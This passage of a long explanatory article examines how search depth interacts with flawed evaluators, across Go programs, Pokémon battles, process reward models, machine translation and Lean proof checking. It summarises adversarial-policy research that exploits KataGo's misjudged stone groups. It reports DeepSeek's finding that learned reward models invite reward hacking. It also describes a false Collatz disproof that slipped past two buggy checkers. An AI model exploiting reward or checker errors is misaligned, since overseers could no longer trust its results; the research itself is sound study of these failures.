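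Averaging can cause this even if the evaluator is perfect. Suppose MCTS explores every move in the worked example equally. Two moves ahead, all the positions that follow A are wins for the program, compared with half of those that follow B. Four moves ahead, the shares are 75% and 62.5%, and six moves ahead they are 69% and 66%. As deeper positions make up more of the search, the average scores of A and B become almost the same, although A wins and B loses.

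Nguyen and Ramanujan's theorem covers games with a critical rate of 1. It states that MCTS with N simulations will show pathology, even with a perfect evaluator, if the exploration constant c satisfies

c ≥ √(N³ / (2 log N))

For 1,000 simulations, c would have to be about 8,500, while the scores run only from −1 to 1. The exploration bonus would overwhelm the scores, and the search would explore evenly. A sensible designer would not choose such a value, so the theorem alone gives little reason to worry about ordinary programs.

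The experiments are stronger evidence, because the effect often appeared at much lower constants. But they used a selection rule without a policy to focus the search, and Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether the effect occurs in real applications. MCTS also showed few signs of pathology in the artificial games where it was first found in minimax.

### KataGo with ten million visits

In the worked example, the errors at the leaves were independent. A learned evaluator can also make the same mistake on a family of positions. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found such a mistake in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

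Researchers trained an adversary program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo and use KataGo's network in its own search. The adversary loses to amateurs, but it learned to create positions in which KataGo misjudges a large, ring-shaped group of its own stones as safe when the group is in danger.

Wang and colleagues tested it against the original KataGo and against a version with an added defence, which prevented a simpler exploit that tricked KataGo into ending the game too early:

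| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Defended | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Defended | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | Original | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, and ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The extra search helped, but KataGo probably still lost more often than it won. With only 50 games, the 95% interval for its opponent's win rate runs from about 58% to 84%.

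For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99%. Its estimate then switched to a loss, often just one move before the capture. Averaging didn't correct the error, perhaps because nearly every position before the capture had the same mistaken score. The search has to follow a line through the capture to find any evidence against that score, and by then it may be too late to save the stones.

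An evaluator's error can be harmless if it is similar at every leaf, because it then doesn't change how the moves rank. Zuckerman and colleagues describe a study of a chess endgame with this kind of error, in which deeper search made the scores less accurate but could still improve the choice of moves. KataGo's error, however, affects only certain positions, so it can make a dangerous move look better than a safe one.

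Other superhuman Go programs make the same mistake. Without further training, the same adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from the adversary's games and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. Checking KataGo's evaluation with another program of the same kind might therefore not have exposed the error.

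### What training changed by 2024

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its training games from positions like these. A network from May 2023, using only 32 visits per move, then won all 50 of its games against the original adversary. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against a network trained this way at 4,096 visits per move and 17.5% at 100,000.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested new adversaries against KataGo. One won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. KataGo's developer added positions from the new attacks to its training, but another adversary won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network, the latest in the study, even at 65,536 visits.

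Tseng and colleagues also tried defences of their own. In each of nine rounds, they trained a version of KataGo against the current adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The last adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. They also built a Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's, and it lost 78% of games at the same number of visits.

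Training therefore protected KataGo against attacks it had seen but not against close variants that human players find no harder to handle. Since changing the type of network didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training itself is the cause. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) offers some support, finding that AlphaZero's value function could generalise poorly even when its policy played an optimal strategy. A program that plays well may rarely reach the positions it would need to train on to correct its evaluator.

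More search defeated some of the attacks. Another adversary, trained against the final network from the nine rounds, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Whether search can correct an error in Go seems to depend on the particular error as well as the number of visits.

### Go problems with a provable ending

In *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go*, Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined errors that search did correct. In a life-and-death problem, one player tries to save a group of stones and the other tries to capture it. Their program counts the group as saved only when the opponent couldn't capture it even with unlimited moves in a row, so the result is certain. It also identifies the part of the board that matters and ignores moves elsewhere, so the search can reach the end of the problem.

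In one problem, Black can survive by letting White capture several stones and then capturing some of White's in return. This pattern is rare, and the network wrongly favoured White in two consecutive positions, scoring the first at .99 for White and the second at −.61 for Black on a scale from −1 to 1.

The search gradually corrected its averages and proved that Black survives. This took about 522,000 positions, or 47,000 when the program could reuse patterns it had already proved elsewhere in the tree. In a similar problem, the network gave Black .99 in a position that White wins, and the search brought the score down to −.95. In a third, the network was wrong after each of the first two moves but right after the third, so a slightly deeper search would have reached correct scores.

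These cases show that search can overcome a very confident mistake, but not how often it does. Shih and colleagues gave their program five minutes for each of 106 problems. It solved 83, and they chose seven of those to discuss.

Search can correct an evaluator's error if it reaches positions beyond the error, where the game is over or the evaluator is right again. In the life-and-death problems, those positions were close enough to reach. The adversary beat KataGo by creating positions where the evaluator's scores stayed wrong almost until the capture.

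### Early and late turns in Pokémon

If this rule is right, the same evaluator should do more harm early in a game than near the end. *PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) found this pattern in competitive Pokémon. Its program plays battles in which each player has two Pokémon on the field. Both players choose their actions at the same time, chance affects the results, and a battle usually lasts 5 to 20 turns. The program searches a few turns ahead and uses a value network to score the leaves.

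Yu collected 33 late-game positions for which a separate calculation could certify a range containing the true value. The worst network's own estimates fell outside that range 79% of the time. But when the program searched with that network, or with any other network tested, its final estimate was inside the range for all 33 positions. Searches that looked only one turn ahead did worse, and their errors tended to follow the network's.

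The errors remained early in the game. On a scale from −1 to 1, one network from early in training overestimated its results by .28 on the first two turns but by only .01 after turn seven. In battles against people online, the search's estimates were more accurate than the network's, but they were also much less accurate in the first three turns than from turn eight onwards. Yu concludes that deeper search masks the early-game overestimates without fixing them.

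More computation doesn't necessarily make a search much deeper. If a search must cover three plausible moves at every turn, each extra move of depth takes three times as much computation. At that rate, the increase from 4,096 to ten million visits in the KataGo tests, which was about 2,400-fold, would add only about seven moves of depth.

Yu's program had the same difficulty. With four times its usual search budget, it won only 50.8% of games against its ordinary version, because most of the extra search considered more alternatives at the same depth. Yu then let it consider more of its own actions on later turns. With the larger budget, this raised the share of searches that looked at least three turns ahead from 18% to 56%, and the program won 56.6% of games. An even stronger setting showed no noticeable advantage against people online.

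Yu also retrained the part of the network that estimates value, using only the final results of games. The retrained part still gave positions that were certain to be lost an average score of 0.22, where a positive score predicts a win. Yu attributes this error to self-play reaching such positions too rarely.

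## Learned verifiers in language-model reasoning

Unlike a finished game of Go, a language model's finished solution to a mathematics problem usually doesn't give the search a definite result. A learned verifier therefore has to score the solution, and in many systems it also scores every partial solution. What a verifier can score accurately depends on how its developers labelled its training data.

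### What a verifier learns from its labels

The simplest way to train a verifier is to label whole solutions. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) describes a verifier trained on solutions labelled only by whether the final answer was right. The verifier then scored new solutions, and the program returned the highest-scoring one. This method needs only a list of correct answers, but the labels don't show which steps are correct. A solution with nine good steps and a slip in the tenth is labelled wrong, and one with two mistakes that cancel out is labelled right.

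People can label each step instead. Song, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, mention a process reward model trained on 800,000 human-labelled steps. These labels are expensive, and they show whether a step is correct rather than whether it makes progress towards a solution.

A cheaper method estimates a step's value from sampled continuations. A language model completes the unfinished solution N times, and if K of the completions reach the correct answer, the label is K/N. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, point out that such labels are noisy and that standard training treats them as exact. Their training data used 16 continuations per step. If the true chance of success is .5, a label from 16 continuations has a standard error of .125, so two equally good steps could easily get labels of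 about .4 and .6.

More continuations would reduce the noise, but the labels would still depend on the model that wrote the continuations. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes how a wrong step can get a high label because the model usually corrects the mistake later. The label may be a fair estimate of the step's value for that model, but it is misleading as a judgement of whether the step is correct.

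A verifier can also learn from labels produced by a stronger model than the one it later guides. Suppose the labelling model correctly completes a half-finished solution 80% of the time and the guided model only 50%. A verifier that has learned its labels perfectly will overestimate the guided model's chance of success by 30 percentage points. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, tested a verifier on continuations by a weaker model and found that its scores were too high on average, especially on unfamiliar problems.

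*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared three sources of step labels by how well the resulting verifiers found errors in solutions. Human labels did best despite being the smallest dataset, with 264,000 examples. Labels from a language model acting as judge came second. Continuation labels did worst despite being the largest dataset, although they did well on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The human labels covered only one collection of competition problems, but the verifier trained on them also did well on harder problems. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), automatic labels can still be worse than those from people or model judges, although filtering by consensus can make them more reliable.

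### The empty translations

Machine translation researchers had found years earlier that better search could produce worse text. A translation model builds a sentence word by word and assigns each possible translation a probability. Translation systems usually use beam search to look for the most probable translation, so the model's own probability serves as the evaluator.

Beam search doesn't always find the most probable translation, and for a long time nobody knew how often it failed to. Checking every possibility is impractical because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 words, there are more possible translations of up to 20 words than atoms in the observable universe. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) introduced an exact search method. Adding a word always lowers a translation's probability, so the method discards any partial translation already less probable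 than the best complete one found so far.

They ran it on 2,169 English sentences with a model that translated into German. BLEU, a score from 0 to 100, measures how closely a translation matches one by a human translator:

| Search | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam of 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

For more than half the sentences, the model's most probable translation was no text at all. For example, if a good translation has 30 words with a typical probability of .7 each, its total probability is about 1 in 44,000, so an empty translation with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is more probable. Beam search would never compare the two, because it would drop the empty translation at the start, when at least ten possible first words are more probable.

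The problem was worst for long sentences. The empty translation was the most probable one for nearly all sentences of more than 40 tokens. A stronger model still gave the empty translation the highest probability for 25.8% of sentences, and *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) describes the problem as common.

Stahlberg and Byrne also tried to correct the bias towards short text. When they required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the original, exact search still often returned translations only 30% to 50% as long. Dividing each score by the translation's length corrected this, but exact search then scored 36.4 BLEU on a subset of the sentences, slightly below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search. The translation program had therefore worked well partly because its search was too weak to find the translations the model rated highest.

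### Where guidance has helped

In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a value function for long mathematical solutions. DeepSeek models of four sizes wrote solutions to about 50,000 problems. The researchers cut each solution at four random points, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote a new ending from each. The researchers labelled each result as correct, incorrect or unfinished. After they removed problems that the small model never solved, 2.5 million examples remained. The value function learned to predict the label from any point in the text, so the researchers did not have to divide solutions into steps.

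In the search, the program writes a number of blocks of up to 4,096 tokens each, keeps the better half, writes two continuations of each, and repeats. The finished solutions then vote on the answer, and solutions with higher scores get more weight. Ordinary majority voting writes the same number of independent solutions and returns the most common answer, without any evaluator. The researchers compared the methods on 120 problems from four high-school competitions:

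| Model that writes the solutions | Solutions per problem | Majority vote | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 256 | 39.7% | 45.7% |
| 7 billion | 128 | 50.5% | 56.4% |
| 14 billion | 64 | 59.6% | 61.0% |

For the smallest model, weighting the votes of independent solutions by their scores raised accuracy to 43.2%. Guiding the search added another 2.5 percentage points, or about three problems out of 120. When the researchers replaced their value function with either of two existing process reward models, guidance improved on weighted voting by only 0.4 points.

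The gain was also smallest for the largest model, and guided search lowered its accuracy on one of the four competitions from 67.0% to 59.6%. The value function had learned how often a 1.5-billion-parameter model would finish a solution, which may not predict well what a model nine times as large can finish. The final vote worked much better than returning the single highest-scoring solution, probably because one overrated solution can't easily outvote many that agree.

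Guidance has also helped with software engineering. In *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025) worked on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an AI agent has to fix real problems in published code. The agent edits files and runs commands inside a container, an isolated working copy of a computer system. The search program can't reliably save and restore the container's state, so it can't use MCTS, which has to try several continuations from the same point.

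The researchers used two simpler methods. In one, the model proposes several next actions, a learned value function scores them, and the agent carries out only the best. In the other, the agent makes several complete attempts in fresh containers, and the value function picks one. They trained it on 80,000 attempts at other problems, labelled by whether each attempt had succeeded. On a random sample of 50 benchmark problems, the success rates were:

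| Method | Fine-tuned Qwen model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 22.8% | 22.0% |
| Best next action | 32.4% | 29.2% |
| Best of 5 attempts | 32.3% | 34.0% |
| Both | 40.0% | 40.0% |

With more attempts and more candidate actions, the Qwen model solved 40.8% of the full benchmark, a record at the time for models with downloadable weights. The two methods worked well together, and neither requires much search. The full-benchmark run made 15 attempts and considered eight candidates for each action, so the value function had far fewer chances to overrate one than in a search over thousands.

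### How beam search discards every right path

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that guidance can help when the sampling budget is small but hurt as it grows. They compared verifier-guided beam search with repeated sampling, which generates N independent solutions. A problem counted as solved if any final solution had the right answer. Beam search did better with few samples, but repeated sampling had overtaken it by 32 samples.

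The decline occurred with two language models, two sets of mathematics problems, and both outcome-trained and step-level verifiers. Yu and colleagues attribute it to verifiers that rank candidates wrongly, which can lead the search to discard every valid partial solution. They published a journal version, *On the Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Beam Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, in 2026.

An example shows how a larger budget can cause this. Suppose a solution takes five steps and the policy gets each step right half the time, so a single attempt succeeds 1 time in 32. At the first step, the policy also has a 5% chance of making a particular mistake that the verifier overrates. The verifier scores every partial solution containing this mistake at .85, correct ones at .76, and all others much lower. The .85 and .76 come from a case Song and colleagues report, in which a process reward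 model scored a step with a calculation error above a correct one.

With a budget of N, the beam search samples N first steps, keeps the best quarter, writes four continuations of each, and repeats. When N is 4, it keeps only one partial solution at a time. The mistake that the verifier overrates appears among the first four candidates only 19% of the time, so the search usually avoids it.

When N is 32, the search keeps eight partial solutions, but the mistake appears among the first 32 candidates 81% of the time. If it appears once, its four continuations take four of the eight places at the second step, and their sixteen continuations fill all eight at the third. The search has then discarded every correct partial solution and can't recover one by extending those that remain.

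The chance that at least one final solution is right is then:

| N | Repeated sampling | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12% | 60% |
| 8 | 22% | 65% |
| 16 | 40% | 44% |
| 32 | 64% | 19% |
| 128 | 98% | 0.1% |

Repeated sampling improves steadily because no attempt can displace another. The example is pessimistic, since a real verifier might lower a flawed solution's score once the mistake led to nonsense. Splitting the budget among several separate beam searches also helps, because an overrated start can then crowd out the alternatives only in its own search. Wang, Zhou and colleagues did this in their value-guided search when the budget was large.

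Yu and colleagues measured only whether a right answer was among the samples. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, measured accuracy after the program had chosen a final answer. They tested one language model and its process reward model on 23 sets of problems. Best-of-8 reached an average accuracy of 72.7%, compared with 71.9% for the better of two forms of beam search and 71.2% for MCTS. These differences weren't statistically significant, but the tree searches generated considerably more text.

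At least one of the eight independent solutions was right on 79.8% of problems, so the verifier often failed to recognise a right answer that was available. Its scores were also less reliable for early steps. The correlation between score and final correctness was about .5 near the end of a solution and .37 ten steps earlier, and it was lower on kinds of problems that the verifier hadn't trained on. This helps explain why best-of-N, which used the score after the last step, did so well. The MCTS program also relied only on the scores of finished solutions. A search that always extended the highest-scoring unfinished solution was right only 46% of the time.

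### When the search rule is at fault

Accuracy can also fall with more search for reasons other than poor scores. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026), Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues ran an AlphaZero-style search with Llama 2, a 2023 language model, and a value function trained on final answers. On GSM8K, average accuracy fell from 56.7% to 53.6% when they raised the budget from about 7,000 to about 17,000 tokens per problem. On Game24, a puzzle of combining four numbers to make 24, it fell from 84.3% to 82.9%.

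The researchers found that in failed searches, most visits had gone to a few candidate steps and very few to the others. The program then chose its next step largely by the number of visits. More simulations made the imbalance worse.

Their repair used a procedure called sequential halving to divide the search's simulations at the root. With eight candidate steps and 24 simulations, for example, the search gives each candidate one simulation and drops the worse half. It gives the remaining four candidates two simulations each, drops two of them, and gives the last two four each. This ensures that the search examines every starting candidate and divides simulations equally between close rivals. A second change adds random noise to the policy's probabilities when the search picks its starting candidates.

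With the same language model and value function, accuracy at the large budget rose to 58.4% on GSM8K and 85.3% on Game24. In a separate test on GSM8K, removing sequential halving lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, and removing the noise lowered it by 1.7 points. The value function was therefore good enough for more search to help, at least up to this budget, once the search used its scores differently.

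### Verifiers that estimate their own reliability

A search could avoid relying on a verifier's unreliable scores if there were a way to identify them. Song and colleagues estimated how reliable a process reward model's scores were by running the model many times with randomly chosen parts of its network switched off. In the case where the model scored the calculation error above the correct step, the wrong step's scores had a standard deviation of about .18, compared with .03 for the correct step. Their program devotes extra effort to promising but uncertain steps, and they report that it was more accurate than other search methods on two sets of competition problems.

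They also prove that the loss of accuracy can grow in proportion to the number of steps if the search ignores uncertainty, but grows only slightly faster than the square root of that number if the search averages more and more scores as it proceeds. The proof assumes that these repeated scores average out to the true value, so it doesn't cover errors like the one in the beam search example, where every run of the verifier would overrate the same mistake.

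*Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search*, also from 2026, reports a negative result for a similar method with the same name. A separate network predicted when the process reward model would be wrong, and the search tried more continuations at those points. The network predicted well on new examples of the kind it had trained on. But with instruction-tuned models, the search only matched ordinary beam search, and with models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers, it did increasingly worse as the budget grew. The paper attributes this to distribution shift caused by the search, which makes both the verifier and the network that predicts its errors less reliable.

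Other researchers have built the estimate of reliability into the verifier. Li and colleagues' BetaPRM predicts two numbers for each step, the chance of success μ and a concentration κ, which is higher when the verifier is more certain. Training uses the count of successful continuations, such as 12 out of 16, and rewards the verifier for giving that count a high probability. The uncertainty of a score is then

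σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

A step with μ = .80 and κ = 3 has an uncertainty σ of .20, while one with μ = .75 and κ = 74 has a σ of .05. If the program applies a form of pessimism by subtracting σ from each score, the second step scores higher, .70 to .60, although its predicted chance of success is lower.

Li and colleagues tested BetaPRM on mathematics problems with images, using it to choose among 16 solutions. Its choices were on average 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points more accurate than those of a standard process reward model, depending on the underlying network. They also let the program stop early if the leading solution's pessimistic score was higher than every other solution's optimistic score. Otherwise, the program returned to a doubtful step in one of the other solutions and wrote new continuations from there. This improved accuracy while using up to a third fewer tokens than always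 writing 16 solutions.

BetaPRM doesn't correct for labels that come from a stronger model. Qiao and colleagues designed BayesianPRM to handle both problems. It combines several predictions, gives more weight to those that seem most reliable for the step in question, and then shifts weight towards the lower ones. They tested the verifiers on four sets of problems with images. The calibration error is the average gap between the predicted and actual chance of success:

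| Method | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | – | 51.8% |
| Majority vote of 16 | – | 54.3% |
| Best-of-16, standard verifier | .257 | 55.0% |
| Best-of-16, BetaPRM | .286 | 55.7% |
| Best-of-16, BayesianPRM | .186 | 56.5% |

In this test, BetaPRM's scores were less accurate than the standard verifier's, but it chose slightly better solutions. BayesianPRM cut the calibration error by more than a quarter but improved accuracy by only 1.5 points. This can happen because scores can become more accurate without changing which solution ranks first. Choosing among 16 solutions also keeps the verifier much closer to familiar text than a long guided search does, and the separate error-predicting network failed in guided search.

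### Right answers by wrong reasoning

Most of these experiments count a solution as correct if its final answer is correct. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, asked people to check the reasoning as well. The checkers looked for missing steps, faulty logic, calculation errors and misunderstood concepts, and ignored minor slips that didn't affect the answer.

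One study found flawed solutions with right answers in every language model and problem set it examined. Best-of-N, weighted voting, Monte Carlo tree search and tree search guided by a process reward model did not significantly reduce the proportion of these solutions. This makes sense if the verifier learned from final answers, because its training data labelled the same kind of solution as correct. Labelling a step by whether completions from it reach the right answer has a similar weakness, since a completion can get there by faulty reasoning. Language models weren't a dependable substitute for human checkers. Even GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, performed poorly at finding the flawed solutions.

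The problem grows with the number of samples when a question counts as solved if any attempt gets the right answer. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of reaching the right answer by sound reasoning and a 2% chance of reaching it by mistake. After 100 attempts, the chance of at least one right answer is 95%, but the chance of at least one sound solution is only 63%. Yu and colleagues counted solved questions this way, so part of repeated sampling's advantage at large budgets may have come from right answers reached by mistake. Beam search could have benefited too, but probably less, because its final solutions often share the same early steps.

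A model trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer may also learn the faulty reasoning in some of them. Formal proofs avoid this because the proof assistant Lean checks every step, but translating ordinary mathematics into a formal language is still difficult.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 did without step rewards and MCTS

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model of the same name, lists process reward models and MCTS as unsuccessful attempts. The developers instead had the model write complete solutions and used fixed rules to reward correct answers and the required format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) adds that they avoided neural reward models at this stage because they had found that such models may allow reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to exploit the reward model's errors.

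"DeepSeek-R1: Incentivizing Reasoning Capability in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning" gives three reasons against process reward models, which score each step of a solution. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Third, a learned step reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining the reward model in response takes more computing and complicates training.

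The researchers also tried Monte Carlo tree search, hoping to copy AlphaZero's cycle of search and training. They prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps so that the search could branch there, then trained both the policy and the value function on the results. But a partial text has far more possible continuations than a chess position, and a good value function for text proved hard to train. Because the value function guides every step of the search, its weakness kept the cycle from improving the model.

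Most of these objections concern training. The report accepts that MCTS can improve answers when a developer already has a trained value function, which agrees with the results of Wang, Zhou and colleagues. Their value function also avoids the problem of defining a step, because it can score the text at any point. But they kept both it and the language model fixed during the search, so the language model could not learn to exploit the value function's errors.

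Other researchers have since made MCTS work in training by relying on checkable answers. *DeepSearch* (2025) used it to generate solutions for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The search chose promising points to extend from anywhere in the tree instead of starting each time at the root. When the search found only wrong answers, the model learned most from the wrong answer it had been most confident about.

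DeepSeek's experience with one model in early 2025 is weak evidence about what leading developers do now. Balcan and colleagues describe learned verifiers as integral to later mathematical systems. But a developer can also use a verifier to select training data or to choose among finished solutions, so their description doesn't show how many of today's leading models run a tree search while answering.

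## Exact checkers and what they leave unchecked

When an exact checker makes the final decision, as in AlphaProof, the evaluator only guides the search. A bad evaluator can waste computation, but it can't make the checker accept a false result.

An exact check also protects the final result from the optimizer's curse. A sound proof checker never accepts an invalid proof, so a longer search can't find one that passes by mistake. A proof found after a million failures is as certain as one found on the first try. The candidates can come from any source, even one that is nearly always wrong.

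The guarantee depends on checking everything. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Few checks outside mathematics are nearly as thorough.

### The machine-checked proofs of late 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI, over months of repeated, expert-guided work, according to Torres's news digest *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code. It had no human-readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A referee reading one line of code per second, eight hours a day,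 would need about 590 days.

The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains how they checked it. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, some written by outside contributors and in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. They read an exported copy, so any malicious code in the original files could not affect them.

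The statement comes from a project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). It was written well before the proof existed, so nobody had fitted it to the proof, and experts in both Lean and number theory had examined it.

The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran separate checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the main theorems depend on 1,484,729 smaller declarations and assume nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. On November 25, a group at Anthropic posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, and six checking programs accepted it too.

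On the day Alpöge's proof appeared, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that also claimed to prove the hypothesis. People had written this draft in ordinary mathematical prose, and Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. Readers have to check such a draft themselves, and no number of them can give the certainty of a full formal check.

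The other result concerns 3-SAT, a basic problem in computer science. The input is a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three terms to be true, where a term is a variable or its negation. The question is whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every condition. With n variables there are 2^n choices, or about a billion when n is 30. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

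OpenAI announced on October 26, 2026 that its AI had refuted the hypothesis. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, describes the algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a constant factor, the exponent in its running time is

n · log log n / √log n

which grows slightly more slowly than n, and that is enough to refute the hypothesis. OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound that has the same effect.

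Anthropic posted its own refutation the following day, also formalised in Lean. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 without human input, while writing 14 million tokens. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

These accounts don't describe how the models searched, so the proofs are not evidence for or against learned value functions. They do show that even a model that usually fails can be useful when its output is checked exactly. OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in early October, and *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) notes that its AI had solved under 10% of the problems it received. The failures used computing time. Errors are more of a danger in manuscripts without a formal check, and OpenAI's release included Lean code for only about 45% of the manuscripts.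 Mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that three of the manuscripts without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

### A false proof that two checkers accepted

An exact checker is a program, so it can have bugs. The Collatz conjecture says that if you repeatedly halve a number when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof that Lean accepted even though it was false.

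De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's kernel failed to check certain unused parts of a complicated kind of definition. The disproof contained a badly formed expression there, which could make the kernel accept a contradiction, and any statement follows from a contradiction. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of receiving a report that isolated the bug.

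A separately written checker called nanoda also accepted the disproof, because of an unrelated bug. Its developer had already fixed that bug, but Kumar had used a week-old version. If two checkers each wrongly accept one faulty proof in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both will accept only one in a million. This proof passed both because Lean's kernel skipped an expression that the old nanoda wrongly allowed. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

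Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubted that second checkers were worthwhile and knew of no case where one had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. De Moura's account, published two days later, gives some evidence to the contrary. An OpenAI system specialised in security had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda, a second checker, caught all of them.

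By November, two of the checkers that had accepted the Riemann proof had formal proofs that they can't accept a false one, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. A hidden bug in the kernel is therefore an unlikely way for the result to be wrong.

### How a small flaw grows

Most checks are much less reliable than Lean, and a small flaw matters more as correct answers become rarer. Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, and the check accepts every right answer but also accepts a wrong one with probability f. Out of all attempts, a share p is right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

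p / (p + (1 − p)f)

| Attempts that are right (p) | f = 1% | f = 0.1% | f = 0.01% | f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 99% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 1% | 50% | 91% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 50% | 91% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9% | 50% | 100% |

A check that accepts only one in a thousand wrong answers can still accept mostly wrong answers when right ones are rare. If 1% of attempts are right and the check accepts all of those, 91% of the answers it accepts are right. On a harder problem, where only 0.01% of attempts are right, that falls to 9%, because there are about a hundred times as many wrong answers for every right one.

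More attempts don't make an accepted answer more likely to be right. Suppose 1% of attempts are right (p), the check accepts 1% of wrong answers (f), and a program keeps trying until the check accepts something. Within 100 attempts, it returns a right answer 44% of the time, a wrong one 43% of the time, and nothing the other 13%. With unlimited attempts, it always returns an answer, but that answer is right only 50% of the time.

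*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2026) develops this point for programs written by language models and checked by unit tests. Resampling can't reduce the chance that the tests accept a wrong program, so accuracy has an upper limit no matter how much computation is used. On two standard sets of programming tasks whose tests have limited coverage, weaker models also produced more false positives. Some weak models therefore can't match a single attempt by a strong enough model, however many attempts they make.

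The study also found that when wrong answers were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten. This can happen because the easy problems are solved early. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem in half of a set on any attempt, can never solve the rest, and the tests accept 1% of wrong programs. After a few attempts, most of the remaining problems are ones the model can't solve, so any program the tests accept is increasingly likely to be wrong. If the penalty for accepting a wrong program is four times the reward for accepting a right one, the best limit is seven attempts. If the penalty and reward are equal, it is 14.

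When a check sometimes accepts wrong answers, a learned evaluator can raise the share of accepted answers that are right, which it can't do under an exact check. With f at 0.1%, if the evaluator guides the search so that 1% of the finished candidates are right instead of 0.01%, that share rises from 9% to 91%. This assumes that f stays the same, but an evaluator that prefers candidates that merely look right may raise f by sending the check more of the wrong answers that the check tends to accept.

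### Programs scored by running them

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, presented in May 2025, searches for programs. A user supplies a starting program and a function that runs each new version and scores the result. Gemini language models propose changes to the code, and AlphaEvolve stores each version with its score. It shows the models some of the better and more varied versions when it asks for further changes.

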